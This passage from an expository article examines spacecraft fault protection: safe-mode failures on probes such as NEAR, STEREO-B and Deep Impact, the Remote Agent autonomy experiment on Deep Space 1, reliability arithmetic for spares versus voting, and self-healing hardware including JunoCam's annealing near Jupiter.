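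Each response made some sense for the fault it was written for, but together they led to the loss of the spacecraft because the protective mode did not check whether the new orientation was thermally safe. The second corrupted setting also kept the antenna from pointing at Earth, so operators could not see what was happening. The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that these were inadequate to catch the original mistake.

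NEAR, a probe built by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, was nearly lost on its way to the asteroid Eros. On 20 December 1998, it fired its main engine to match the asteroid's speed. The engine's normal start-up jolt exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration that engineers had set too low, and the software stopped the burn within seconds. The engine was healthy, and because the burn had to happen on time, stopping it was more dangerous than allowing the harmless jolt.

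The stored instructions for an aborted burn lacked a command, and the probe lost control of its orientation after it stopped the burn. Its thrusters fired thousands of times and used about 29 kilograms of fuel before it settled with its solar panels facing the Sun. Operators regained contact after 27 hours. The review board explained the abort and found the missing command, but it could not fully explain why the tumbling lasted so long, partly because the probe's recorder had lost its data when the voltage fell.

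NEAR flew past Eros three days after the failed burn and entered orbit on another approach in February 2000, about 13 months late. On-board protection contributed to both the emergency and the recovery. The recovery also depended on a generous fuel reserve and the probe's ability to meet the asteroid again.

STEREO-B was one of two NASA spacecraft that observed the Sun from different positions along Earth's orbit. In 2014, its operators were preparing for more than three months in which the Sun would block normal communication. Its command-loss timer would restart the spacecraft after 72 hours without a command, and they could not prevent this during the gap. They decided to test the restart beforehand, while they could still help. The other spacecraft, STEREO-A, had already survived the same test.

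STEREO-B restarted on 1 October as planned, but its signal soon disappeared. Engineers concluded from the last fragments of data that its star tracker had not yet found its guide stars and that a faulty gyroscope was indicating a rotation that did not exist. The control system corrected for this false reading and set the spacecraft spinning. The solar panels could no longer stay pointed at the Sun, and the spacecraft lost power.

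The test was sensible, but it led to the loss of STEREO-B because a gyroscope was faulty and the restart came when the spacecraft had no second measurement to compare with the bad one. Skipping the test might not have saved the spacecraft, since the same restart was due during the gap. Operators heard from it again in August 2016, after almost 23 months, but it was spinning and they could not keep control of it. NASA stopped its recovery efforts in October 2018.

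Deep Impact's case is less certain. After its comet encounter in 2005, the probe went on to study other targets, and operators last heard from it on 8 August 2013. NASA never established why it fell silent, but suspected the way its computers recorded time. The clock counted tenths of a second from the start of 2000 and stored the count in 32 binary digits. Such a counter runs out after

$$2^{32} \times 0.1 \text{ s} \approx 429{,}500{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 4{,}971 \text{ days}$$

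which falls on 11 August 2013, three days after the last contact. Engineers thought that the computers then restarted over and over, leaving the probe unable to control its orientation.

A restart is a good response to a passing fault, such as a bit flipped by radiation, but it doesn't fix a clock value that is still too large when the computer comes back on. An identical spare computer would have reached the same limit at the same moment. Operators could have corrected the software if they had noticed the problem in time, but once the restarts began, the computer was probably too unstable to receive a correction.

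People had set the low acceleration limit and entered the wrong memory address, and the clock limit had been in Deep Impact's software since before launch. The only failing part was STEREO-B's gyroscope. More spare hardware would have done little for the other three probes, which needed better checks on their settings and on what a protective response would do.

### Ten days before Pluto

Safe mode left the operators of New Horizons, the NASA probe that flew past Pluto in 2015, just enough time to respond to a computer overload. On 4 July, ten days before closest approach, the probe's main computer overloaded because it was compressing images while storing the commands for the flyby. The probe switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and began signalling Earth. Operators lost contact for less than an hour and a half.

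The response was appropriate for an overloaded computer, but it interrupted preparations for the Pluto flyby on 14 July, which no one could postpone. The flyby sequence was due to start on 7 July, and a message and its reply took about nine hours, so operators had time for seven or eight exchanges. They found that the hardware was sound and that the conflict came from the timing of the commands. They returned control to the main computer, reloaded the files that the switch had removed and started the sequence on schedule. The mission lost some observations from those three days but kept the ones closest to Pluto.

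The same fault during the flyby would have left no time for this. The team had planned for that by suspending the usual safe mode for the encounter. If the computer failed then, the probe would restart and rejoin its stored sequence.

### What the counts and the survivors leave out

*A Study of On-Orbit Spacecraft Failures* (Tafazoli, 2009) covers 156 failures on 129 spacecraft between 1980 and 2005. Attitude and orbit control accounted for 32 percent of the failures and electrical power for 27 percent. This broadly matches the cases here, in which a probe that could no longer point itself soon ran short of power or lost its radio link. But most of the spacecraft orbited Earth, and a count of failed subsystems does not show whether fault protection helped or made matters worse.

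*Modeling Spacecraft Safe Mode Events* (Imken et al., 2018) uses records from interplanetary missions to model how often probes enter safe mode and how long they take to recover. Mission planners can use the model to allow for lost time, especially on probes whose engines must run for months. The model doesn't measure how many probes would have been lost without safe mode, which we would need to know to judge how much protection safe mode gives.

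The Voyagers' survival is a poor guide to that number. If a probe of their design had only a 22 percent chance of lasting 49 years, two such probes, failing independently, would both last that long about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). Their survival therefore would not rule out a design that usually fails sooner. The evidence is weaker still, since people write about the Voyagers largely because they lasted, and the two probes share a design and a team of operators, so they are not really independent cases.

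Survival also depends on money. Foust reports that the Voyagers cost NASA about $5–7 million a year and that the agency is reconsidering its near-automatic extensions of old missions. A probe's flight record can end because its funding ends, even if its hardware still works.

Lost probes leave the least evidence of why they failed. Investigators could reconstruct Mars Global Surveyor's last hours because they had its final alarms and a history of the commands sent to it. For Deep Impact, they had a plausible calculation but no data from the failure. If protective responses sometimes destroy probes quickly and silently, the record will undercount those cases. It may also undercount successes, since a probe that recovers from a minor fault in a few hours attracts little attention.

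Engineers on Earth made most of the difficult repairs, partly because of how they had divided the work. They gave the software on Voyager thresholds, spares and a few fixed responses, and kept diagnosis for themselves. Nobody equipped the probe to read its own memory, recognise a failed chip and move the code, so we cannot tell from the 2024 repair whether software could have done it.

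## Experiments with on-board diagnosis and planning

Software can diagnose many faults without a separate rule for each one if it has a model of how a probe's parts behave. In May 1999, NASA gave such software temporary control of the Deep Space 1 probe. The software responded correctly to every fault the experimenters simulated, but people on Earth had to find the programming error that stopped it partway through its first run.

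### Reasoning from a model

The rules described earlier link a symptom to a response that engineers chose in advance. In *model-based diagnosis*, engineers instead describe each part and how the parts connect. A valve might be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed, and each of these "modes" implies something about the flow through it. The software works out a response during the flight:

1. It notes each command and uses the model to predict what the sensors should read afterwards.
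2. It compares the prediction with the actual readings.
3. If they disagree, it searches for a combination of modes that would explain the readings, starting with the most likely.
4. It searches the same model for the cheapest way to meet the current goal with what still works.

Livingstone, the diagnosis program on Deep Space 1, used qualitative models, which might treat an electric current as zero or non-zero without specifying how many amps. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) explain in *Remote Agent Experiment* that such models are much easier to write and check than detailed numerical ones. Such models are still enough to identify a failed thruster from the direction in which the probe drifts off its heading.

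The engineers also gave most parts an "unknown" mode for behaviour that no other mode could explain. With it, Livingstone could detect that a part had failed in a way nobody had foreseen, but it had little basis for predicting what that part would do next.

### Using a test to separate two explanations

Suppose a probe opens a valve to fire thruster A, which should start it turning, but its rotation sensor still reads zero. In this invented example, the probability is 0.002 that the valve is stuck closed, 0.001 that the thruster is blocked and 0.001 that the sensor is stuck at zero. Two faults at once would be far less likely, so the software can ignore that possibility for now. Given the zero reading, there is a 75 percent chance that thruster A produced no thrust and a 25 percent chance that the sensor is stuck.

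Acting on the more likely explanation could be dangerous. If the sensor is stuck, the probe is already turning, and firing a backup thruster in the same direction would make it turn faster. STEREO-B was lost in much the same way, after its control system relied on a faulty gyroscope.

A short pulse from thruster B, which has its own valve and turns the probe the opposite way, is a safer test.

| Explanation | Sensor reading after the test | What the probe is doing |
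|---|---|---|
| Thruster A produced no thrust | Turning in B's direction | Turning slowly, at a rate it can measure and correct |
| The sensor is stuck | Zero | Not turning, because the two pulses cancel |

If the sensor shows a turn, the probe should stop using thruster A. The test doesn't show whether the valve or the thruster failed, but the response is the same for both.

If the sensor still reads zero, it is probably stuck. The alternative is that neither thruster fired, which has a probability of 0.003 × 0.003 = 0.000009 if their failures are independent. The prior probability of a stuck sensor is 0.001, so given the zero reading, a stuck sensor is about 99 percent likely. But an empty propellant tank would stop both thrusters at once, so the calculation is reliable only if the model includes such shared causes.

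### Remote Agent's design and authority

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test new technologies, including Remote Agent, which combined Livingstone with a planner and an executive. Operators gave Remote Agent goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and it worked out the detailed commands.

The planner turned the goals into a schedule that obeyed the probe's operating constraints, such as not taking pictures while the engine was running. Planning took 50 to 90 minutes on the flight computer. The executive broke each task into commands and used Livingstone's estimate of the hardware's state to check that they had worked.

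If the camera failed to turn on, for example, the executive would request a recovery from Livingstone, which might be as simple as repeating the command. The plan could continue if it had enough spare time for the recovery. If every recovery failed, the executive would discard the plan, put the probe in standby and have the planner generate a new plan that did not need the camera.

Remote Agent could command the ion engine, the camera, navigation, pointing and some of the power switches. It sent these commands through the ordinary flight software, and a separate program handled all its messages. Operators or the probe's standard fault protection could disable Remote Agent with a single command. The engineers set Remote Agent to react slightly sooner than the standard protection. If Remote Agent did not resolve a fault quickly enough, the standard protection would shut it down and deal with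 the fault.

Specialists in each subsystem also reviewed the commands Remote Agent had produced in ground tests, and its team monitored the flight experiment around the clock.

### Four simulated faults

The experimenters simulated faults by feeding Remote Agent false readings. In one case, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. Remote Agent tried repeatedly to turn it off, then made a new plan that left the camera on. When a device stopped communicating over the probe's data link, the planned recovery was to reset the device's connection.

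If a thruster valve stuck closed, Livingstone could use the resulting pointing error to narrow the fault to one of two valves. The exact valve did not have to be identified, because switching to another control mode would work in either case. The scenarios also included a failed sensor, which Livingstone could diagnose because the engineers had modelled sensors as parts that can fail.

JPL reports that Remote Agent found the correct response to all four simulated faults. This is good evidence that the software could reason from its models on a flight computer and act on the result. It is weaker evidence that the software could handle unforeseen faults, because the experimenters had chosen faults that the models covered.

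### The deadlock

The experiment began on 17 May. The planner soon searched for a plan in a different order than it had on the ground, which surprised the team. The file of asteroids to photograph differed from the one in the test, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan, and Remote Agent then handled the simulated camera fault.

At about 7 a.m. the next day, the team realised that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine as planned. Remote Agent was still running but had stopped carrying out its plan. The probe was in no apparent danger. The team requested more information from Remote Agent, then ended the run.

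By late afternoon they had found the cause. The programmers had left out a critical section, a safeguard that stops two processes from interfering with each other at a sensitive moment. If the processes ran in the wrong order, each waited indefinitely for the other, which is called a deadlock.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the processes had run thousands of times on the ground without deadlocking. Those runs could still have missed a rare deadlock. If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of deadlock, 3,000 independent runs would all succeed about 5 percent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The timing on the probe may also have differed from that on the ground, which would make the ground tests a poor guide however many there were.

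The team wrote a correction and designed a six-hour run to cover the objectives they had missed, then tested both overnight. Deep Space 1's managers approved the new run but rejected the correction because it had not been tested enough. They judged that another deadlock was unlikely in six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case one occurred.

The second run, on 21 May, included three simulated faults and met the remaining objectives. During the run, a message about the ion engine was unexpectedly lost before it reached Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state became wrong. The error did no harm, and the engineers had already known that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Model-based diagnosis can go wrong when readings do not arrive, even if the model is correct.

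Remote Agent dealt with the simulated faults, but people resolved the deadlock in its executive. Livingstone's models described the probe's hardware and did not cover such a deadlock.

### Goals as a form of fault tolerance

Douglas Bernard, a JPL engineer on the project, told McHale that Remote Agent could not learn or take the place of a human, and that NASA's leaders were not ready to give software complete control of an expensive spacecraft.

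JPL engineers extended the idea of commanding by goals in the Mission Data System, a software architecture for future deep-space missions. A conventional command sequence might turn on a heater once, and separate fault protection would have to detect if it later switched off. A goal could instead require the heater to stay on for six hours. The control software would keep comparing the heater's state with the goal and act on any difference, whether it came from a fault or an ordinary change.

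*Goal-Based Fault Tolerance for Spacecraft Systems* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2002) describes a system designed on the assumption that something unpredictable could happen at any time. Engineers had usually treated faults as rare interruptions to a planned sequence. One practical advantage of the new system is that the control loop that handles faults would also run every day, so engineers would see it working far more often than a separate emergency response. But the loop still needs a way to reach the goal. If the only heater has burned out, the software has to change the goal or find another source of heat.

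Mission teams were slow to adopt these methods. *On-Board Model-Based Fault Diagnosis for Autonomous Proximity Operations* (Schulte and Spencer, 2018) reports that engineers still usually diagnosed faults at the design stage and gave the spacecraft a fixed response to each symptom. It names Cassini's pointing system as one of the few systems that had diagnosed faults on board in flight.

For the mission now called Parker Solar Probe, APL compared its older rule-based fault-protection system with a state machine, which represents a system as a set of states with conditions for moving between them. APL found that the state machine could express all the fault-protection rules it wanted, was easier to review, and was better at handling responses with several decision points. APL chose the rule-based system anyway because it had already flown on many missions.

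Schulte and Spencer's own software uses state machines to distinguish between faults that look the same at first. When it detects a problem, it runs a separate check for each possible cause and starts the matching response when a check confirms one. If it would be unsafe for the vehicle to continue where it is, the software moves it away before diagnosing the fault. They tested the software on drones in flight and in a simulation of a spacecraft capturing a container of Martian samples. Both tests relied on a list of possible faults that the designers had written beforehand.

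### Choosing a test that is also safe

Researchers at the California Institute of Technology developed s-FEAST for situations in which a probe has no time to retreat before it diagnoses a fault. The method chooses actions that should reveal the fault while keeping the probe out of danger (Ragan, 2025, *Planning for an Uncertain Future*).

The probe has to identify its faults to work out where it is heading, but identifying them requires an estimate of its motion. s-FEAST keeps a separate estimate of the probe's motion for each possible fault and weights the estimates by how likely each fault is. It then simulates an action, a possible sensor reading and the updated estimates, and repeats this for several steps. Each simulation follows one branch of a tree of possible futures, and the search spends more time on the promising branches.

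Each step in a branch gets a score $r$ between 0 and 1 for how much the probe would know about the fault. The method then adjusts this score for safety. If the plan looks $K$ steps ahead, the adjusted score is

$$r' = \begin{cases} r_0 + (1-r_0)\,r & \text{if the step is safe enough} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r_0 = \frac{K}{K+1}$$

With four steps, $r_0$ is 0.8, so a plan that is safe throughout scores at least 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. A plan with one unsafe step scores at most 3, however informative it is. The search therefore ranks any safe plan above any unsafe one, and uses information to choose among the safe plans. In the experiments, a step counted as safe enough if the probe had at least a 90 percent chance of avoiding the obstacle and staying within bounds. The software estimated this chance cautiously from a sample of the probe's possible positions.

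Ragan tested the method on a robot that floats on a cushion of air above a very flat floor, which imitates the near-frictionless motion of a spacecraft. The robot was moving towards a model comet, and both thrusters it needed for braking had failed, so it had to turn around before it could slow down. With s-FEAST in control, it identified the failure and avoided the comet, but it crashed when controlled by a version that sought information without considering safety.

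Ragan also ran 1,000 simulated trials of each method in several scenarios. The software always began with 40 possible faults and treated them as equally likely. These are the results for a probe on a collision course:

| Method | Stayed safe with both braking thrusters dead | Stayed safe with braking thrusters 80% weaker and forward thrusters stuck slightly on |
|---|---|---|
| s-FEAST, 200 simulations per decision | 77.8% | 84.9% |
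| s-FEAST, 80 simulations per decision | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Control barrier function: checks that the next step is safe | 39.7% | 3.6% |
| Sequential convex programming: plans a safe path several steps ahead | 35.4% | 0.1% |
| Greedy: takes the most informative action that looks safe for one step | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Random actions | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The barrier and convex-programming methods normally require the probe's state to be known. Ragan adapted them by treating the most likely fault as the true one. They took no action to gather more information until a collision was close, which was often too late. In an easier scenario, where the probe started at rest, they correctly diagnosed only about 20 percent of faults. The greedy and random methods diagnosed faults about as well as s-FEAST in that scenario, but kept the probe safe in only about 17 percent of trials.

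s-FEAST's advantage is large, but it still failed often in the hardest cases. The 90 percent requirement applied to each step, so it did not promise 90 percent safety over a whole run. The robot's computer had 0.78 seconds for each decision, enough for about 85 simulations. In the simulated trials with dead braking thrusters, a similar number kept the probe safe only 62 percent of the time. The robot's success shows that the method can work in real time, but says little about how reliable it is. A flight computer might also be slower, and Ragan lists limited computing power among the reasons why autonomy has spread slowly in space.

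According to Caltech's *A New Approach to Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, s-FEAST would briefly take over the spacecraft's computing power when something seemed wrong, then return control to the ordinary software once it had dealt with the danger. Operators could also have it check the equipment before a risky manoeuvre.

Faults can also be detected by their effect on a task. *Global Task-aware Fault Detection, Identification For On-Orbit Multi-Spacecraft Collaborative Inspection* (2025) simulates several spacecraft inspecting a target together. Each one reports its contribution to a central program, which compares it with a threshold based on what that spacecraft should have been able to see. The program detected faults in the equipment that moves or points a spacecraft, including one that happened to improve the group's overall performance. A lone probe would have to make the comparison itself,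 using software that the same fault might affect.

### Testing software that makes its own plans

Engineers can test fixed responses one by one. A planner can produce new sequences of actions, which is useful when a fault is unfamiliar but gives engineers far more behaviour to test.

Deep Space 1's engineers could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of their most realistic test systems, so they did most of their testing on simpler ones. They designed the planner's tests to include every pair of values for the settings they varied, but some problems appeared only with particular combinations of three values. When designing the tests, they also assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour.

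During the two-day run, the planner might have needed to make a new plan at any of 172,800 seconds. The engineers identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, then tested 88 start times at, near or between them. The tests revealed two more errors. The engineers estimated that the planner would still fail to find a plan in time for about 0.5 percent of start times, or about 14 minutes of the two days, and prepared procedures for that case.

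Correcting errors created more work because each change could introduce new ones. The team's review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. It often preferred to leave a known error in place and design the experiment to avoid it. That is reasonable for a two-day demonstration, but operators could not keep a probe out of difficult situations for decades.

Bernard and colleagues argue that Remote Agent differed only in degree from ordinary fault protection, whose commands also depend on the state of the probe. They say engineers could predict its behaviour within limits and gain confidence in it through testing. But they acknowledge that no method yet existed for describing how it would behave in new situations, so the limits were hard to identify. Their argument is therefore weakest for unforeseen faults, which are a main reason to want such software.

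They suggest concentrating on the parts that stay the same. The reasoning programs would need few changes between missions, so engineers could check them thoroughly once and spread the cost. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used model checking, which systematically explores the possible orders of events in a simplified version of a program. Early in development, they found five errors in how processes interacted, and the programmers agreed that testing would not have found them. The deadlock in flight came from an identical error in a different part of the system, so model checking might well have caught it there. However, building the simplified version took substantial manual work, and checking the reasoning program does not show that its model of the spacecraft is correct.

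Engineers can also limit what the software may do. Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* distinguishes a system's autonomy from its authority to sense, decide and act. A probe might be able to plan a repair but need permission to carry it out. Remote Agent could run a sequence written on Earth, carry out a plan made on Earth or make its own plan, so operators could give it more freedom as they came to trust it. Requiring permission works less well for a probe as distant as Voyager 1.

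A simple backup layer can act at once, but only on problems it can detect. When Remote Agent deadlocked, its components were still running and the probe was healthy, so a watchdog that checked only whether the software was running would have done nothing. People noticed the problem because they were following the plan. A separate timer that limited how long the engine could run would have caught this error without having to diagnose its cause.

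The backup also needs a safe action to take. During cruise, it can shut down the planner and put the probe in safe mode. During an orbit insertion, it would have to finish the manoeuvre itself, perhaps by following a fixed sequence like the one New Horizons carried for its Pluto flyby.

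## Laboratory and flight tests of self-repairing hardware

After software or operators identify a fault, the probe needs hardware that can restore the lost function. The simplest method is to switch to a spare. Rerouting around the damage is harder because the rest of the damaged unit has to keep working. Reversing the damage is harder still, and replacing lost material is the hardest.

Probes have switched to spares in flight for decades. Operators have also sent commands from Earth to move Voyager 1's software away from a failed chip and to restore a camera near Jupiter by heating it. The evidence for chips that retune or heat themselves and for materials that fill their own cracks comes mainly from laboratories.

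### STAR, a computer that replaced its own parts

In 1961, JPL began studying how a computer could keep working for ten years or more on a mission to the outer planets. The result was STAR, an experimental computer that began operating in 1969. *The STAR (Self-Testing And Repairing) Computer* (Avizienis, Gilley and colleagues, 1971) describes a machine divided into separate units for control, arithmetic, logic, memory, and input and output. Each unit had one or more spares, which stayed off until needed. A test-and-repair processor monitored the other units and replaced any that failed.

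This processor checked every word that the units sent each other. A word had 32 bits and travelled along four wires as eight groups of four bits. When the word was a number, seven groups held its value $b$ and the eighth held a check digit:

$$c(b) = 15 - (b \bmod 15)$$

The check digit makes the whole word a multiple of 15. Because 16 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, adding up the eight groups is enough to test the word. If the seven data groups add up to 41, for example, the remainder is 11, so the check digit is 4 and the total is 45.

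If one wire sticks at 1, it adds the same amount (1, 2, 4 or 8) to every group that should have a 0 in that position. The check misses an error only when the total added is a multiple of 15, which would take at least 15 affected groups. A word has only eight groups, so the check always catches any error this causes. It would miss a change from 0000 to 1111 in a single group, because that adds exactly 15.

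The test-and-repair processor also predicted what each unit should be doing and compared this with status signals from the units. It could therefore detect a unit that was transmitting out of turn and garbling the other units' words. When it found an error, it followed a fixed procedure:

1. It stopped the computer and reset every powered unit to a known state.
2. It sent the program back to its last "rollback point", a place from which it could safely restart, and repeated the work from there.
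3. If the same unit failed again, it turned that unit off, turned on a spare and repeated the work once more.

Repeating the work from the rollback point corrected a passing error, such as one caused by a brief power disturbance, without using up a spare. The data from that point had to survive, so programs saved it in two memory units. The operating software also kept track of actions that must not be repeated, which on a probe might include firing a thruster.

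A spare memory unit started out empty, so software had to load its contents. The computer could then give it the failed unit's name, and programs could use the same addresses for their data.

STAR could not use its spares without a working test-and-repair processor, so it ran three copies of that processor, acted on their majority vote and kept two more in reserve. If one copy's output differed from that of the other two, STAR first tried to reset it to match them and replaced it if that failed.

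The engineers built STAR so that they could inject faults and study how it recovered, and it never flew. JPL also designed a flight version for a proposed outer-planet spacecraft, which could use no more than 40 watts and had to have at least a 95 percent chance of lasting 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The reliability predictions for STAR came from calculations based on the failure rates of parts in a 1969 Mars probe, not from a decade of operation.

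### Why spares beat voting on long missions

The main alternative was to run three copies of a unit all the time and accept any result on which at least two agreed. The Saturn V rocket's guidance computer worked this way. Engineers predicted that voting would raise the reliability of the triplicated part from 0.973 to 0.9992 over 250 hours, according to *Design Methods for Fault-Tolerant Navigation Computers* (Avizienis, 1969). Voting also corrects for a fault immediately, whereas a computer with spares has to stop and recover.

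Voting works much less well on a long mission. Suppose that each working unit fails at a constant rate $\lambda$, so its mean life is $1/\lambda$, and that the mission lasts for a time $t$. The chance that one unit survives is

$$R = e^{-\lambda t}$$

If the mission is as long as the unit's mean life, then $\lambda t = 1$ and $R = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$.

A voting system survives if all three units work or if exactly two do. With independent failures and a perfect voter, the probability is

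$$R^3 + 3R^2(1-R) = 3R^2 - 2R^3 \approx 0.31$$

This is worse than a single unit. By the end of the mission, each unit will probably have failed, so a working majority is unlikely. Voting helps only while $R$ is above 0.5, which lasts for the first 69 percent of a unit's mean life.

In *standby sparing*, the spares stay off until the working unit fails. Assume for now that they do not age while they are off and that every switch succeeds. There is then always one unit running and failing at rate $\lambda$, so the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution. A system with two spares survives if there are zero, one or two failures:

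$$e^{-\lambda t}\left(1 + \lambda t + \frac{(\lambda t)^2}{2}\right) = \frac{2.5}{e} \approx 0.92$$

In practice, a switch can fail. *Coverage*, written $c$, is the probability that the system detects a fault and switches to a spare successfully. The system then survives one failure with probability $c$ and two with probability $c^2$:

$$e^{-\lambda t}\left(1 + c\lambda t + \frac{(c\lambda t)^2}{2}\right)$$

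With $c = 0.9$ and $\lambda t = 1$, this gives $2.305/e \approx 0.85$.

| Mission length, in mean lives of one unit | One unit | Two-out-of-three voting | Two spares, perfect coverage | Two spares, coverage 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9900 | 0.9997 | above 0.9999 | 0.9990 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.975 | 0.9998 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

With coverage of 0.9, voting is better for missions shorter than about 3.5 percent of a unit's mean life, which helps explain why voting suited a rocket but not a probe to the outer planets.

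Coverage soon matters more than the number of spares. Even with unlimited spares, a system with coverage of 0.9 would survive the longest mission in the table with probability $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$, slightly lower than the probability with two spares and perfect coverage. Its designers would gain more from better fault detection than from a third or fourth spare.

The calculation also assumes that spares do not age. If they aged as fast as the working unit, two spares with perfect coverage would give a reliability of $1-(1-R)^3 \approx 0.75$ instead of 0.92. Avizienis and colleagues calculated STAR's reliability for both cases. A real spare probably ages at a rate between the two, since turning a unit off prevents some kinds of failure but does not protect it from radiation.

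The other assumptions are harder to correct for. Real parts wear out, so their failure rates rise with age. Failures may also share a cause, and Avizienis warned in 1969 that packing circuits closely made this more likely. A computer also needs all its units to work. If it had eight kinds of unit, each with a 0.92 chance of lasting, the chance that all eight would last would be about 0.51.

### Rerouting around damage

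A probe can sometimes keep using a damaged unit by avoiding the broken part. This can work with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic blocks and connections are set by a file that engineers load into it. If a block fails, engineers can load a new file that moves its work to an unused block, much as Voyager 1's engineers moved code out of the failed memory chip. The repair requires a free block, a test that can locate the bad one and a working way to load the new file.

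If no blocks are free, the chip has to do less. Avizienis calls computers that drop a failed part in this way "partially fault-tolerant" and considers them unsuitable for missions that need constant computing capacity.

Analogue circuits, such as radio amplifiers, can often be adjusted instead. *Integrated Self-Healing for mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* (Bowers, Sengupta and colleagues, 2013) describes a Caltech amplifier chip that retunes itself after damage. Sensors on the chip measure the radio power, current and temperature, and a digital circuit can adjust the transistors' voltages and the network that combines the power from the amplifier's two output stages. There are 262,144 possible settings, and each takes about 3 microseconds to test, so searching them all takes at most 0.8 seconds.

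The researchers used a laser to cut away one output stage bit by bit and ran the search after each cut. With the whole stage gone and the chip on its default setting, the output for a weak signal fell to about 19 percent of its original level. When they used the search both before and after the damage, the output fell to about 47 percent, close to the 50 percent expected with half the output transistors missing. In the best case, the damaged chip produced about three and a half times as much power with retuning as without it.

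Most of the avoidable loss occurred because the surviving stage was still tuned to work with another. Like Cassini's search for contact, the chip's search corrected this without having to identify the damage.

The laser did not hit the sensors or the digital circuit. Radiation would probably affect these parts as well as the amplifier, and if a damaged sensor gave too high a reading of the output power, the search could settle on a poor setting. The laser test therefore shows how the chip responds to local damage but provides little evidence of how it would perform over years in space. The search also began only when the researchers sent the chip a command.

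### Reversing damage with heat

Annealing is heating a material or device to reverse some of its damage. Radiation traps positive charge in a transistor's insulating layers. This changes the voltage at which the transistor turns on and can let current leak through when it should be off. Heat can help neutralise the trapped charge.

*Local Electro-Thermal Annealing for Repair of Total Ionizing Dose-Induced Damage* (Park, Moon and colleagues, 2016) describes a transistor with a built-in heater, developed by the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) with NASA and Samsung. The transistor's gate, the electrode that turns it on and off, wraps around a tiny wire. The gate has two contacts, so a current can pass through it and heat the layers around the wire. Within 200 milliseconds, the heat neutralised the charge that radiation had trapped and returned the transistor's turn-on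 voltage to that of a new device.

IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Healing Transistors for Chip-Scale Starships* describes transistors intended for a chip-sized spacecraft that might reach Alpha Centauri in 20 years. It reports that flash memory made with them could recover about 10,000 times, and working memory about $10^{12}$ times. The chip would power down to heal every few years, perhaps ten times during the flight, so the number of possible recoveries is unlikely to be the limit.

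But another device would have to start the heating and turn the chip back on afterwards. According to New Atlas, the heated region can exceed 900 °C, so the heat has to stay very local. The second contact also requires new circuit designs, which raise production costs. NASA researchers were working on separate heaters that would fit standard chips.

A more recent image sensor can find its own damage. Hackaday's *Self-Healing CMOS Imager to Withstand Jupiter's Radiation Belt* (2026) explains that the chip takes a reading in darkness, when healthy pixels should carry almost no current. If a pixel carries a significant current, the chip passes a larger one through it to heat it. An error in the chip's digital logic triggers a high-voltage pulse, which should heat the damaged circuit. Researchers exposed the sensor to as much radiation as it would receive in 30 days around Jupiter, which left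 it practically unusable. Four rounds of this heating, called annealing, restored the image almost completely. The sensor would still need shielding.

Recovery varies greatly between devices. *Neutron irradiation damage on Silicon Photomultipliers and electrical annealing studies* (2025) reports that 1.35 percent of the damage remained in one light sensor sample and 52.6 percent in another. The unwanted current fell at first, then levelled off despite further heating. In *Total Ionising Dose effects in commercial 4H-SiC MOSFETs*, Kotagama, Renz and colleagues (2025) heated irradiated silicon carbide transistors to up to 300 °C. Those with a flat gate recovered their turn-on voltage almost completely, but those with the gate in a trench recovered only partly.

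*Room Temperature Rejuvenation Technology for Irradiated Gallium Nitride Transistors* (2025) reports that heating irradiated transistors at 400 °C for more than eight hours degraded them further, while a treatment that used electric current often improved them beyond their original performance.

*Proton Radiation Damage and Annealing of COSI p-type Cross-strip HPGe Detectors* (2025) reports tests on a germanium detector for COSI, a gamma-ray telescope. Warming the irradiated detector to room temperature made the damage worse, but heating it further, a process called annealing, repaired much of the damage. The damage had blurred the detector's energy measurements by a factor of about 38. Annealing reduced the blur to 4.08 kiloelectronvolts, 37 percent above the original 2.98. The radiation dose matched the most that COSI would receive in about ten years, and the detector survived seven rounds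 of heating. For the lighter damage expected during COSI's two-year main mission, the researchers estimate that repair at 100 °C would take about two weeks.

A probe therefore needs data on which part is damaged, what it is made of and how much heat it can take. It may also be unable to wait for a period of low radiation, since detectors in orbit keep absorbing radiation while they anneal. *Performance and radiation damage mitigation strategy for silicon photomultipliers* (2025) includes this continued exposure in its model.

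### JunoCam's recovery near Jupiter

The clearest case of annealing on a distant probe is JunoCam, the camera on NASA's Juno orbiter. Its optical unit sits outside the titanium vault that shields much of Juno's electronics. Designers were confident that the camera would last eight orbits of Jupiter, but it worked normally for 34. JPL's *NASA Shares How to Save Camera 370-Million-Miles Away Near Jupiter* (2025) describes what happened when radiation damage began to appear during the 47th orbit.

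The cause seemed to be a voltage regulator in the camera's power supply, but engineers could not confirm this from Earth. They used JunoCam's only heater to warm the camera to 25 °C, much warmer than usual. The images became clear again for several orbits. By orbit 55 the trouble had returned, and by the next orbit nearly all the images were corrupted.

Juno was due to pass close to Jupiter's moon Io in a few weeks. Image processing had not helped, so the team turned the camera's heater up fully. Test images showed little improvement during the first week, then improved greatly a few days before the flyby. When Juno came within 1,500 kilometres of Io on 30 December 2023, the images were almost as good as when the camera launched. The noise returned during the 74th orbit.

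The images improved after each heating and worsened again with more radiation, so the improvement was probably not a coincidence. The evidence for how heating helped is weaker, because engineers could not inspect the regulator and had no identical, unheated camera for comparison. JPL acknowledges that the annealing process is not well understood. The Juno team has since used variations of the technique on several other instruments and engineering subsystems.

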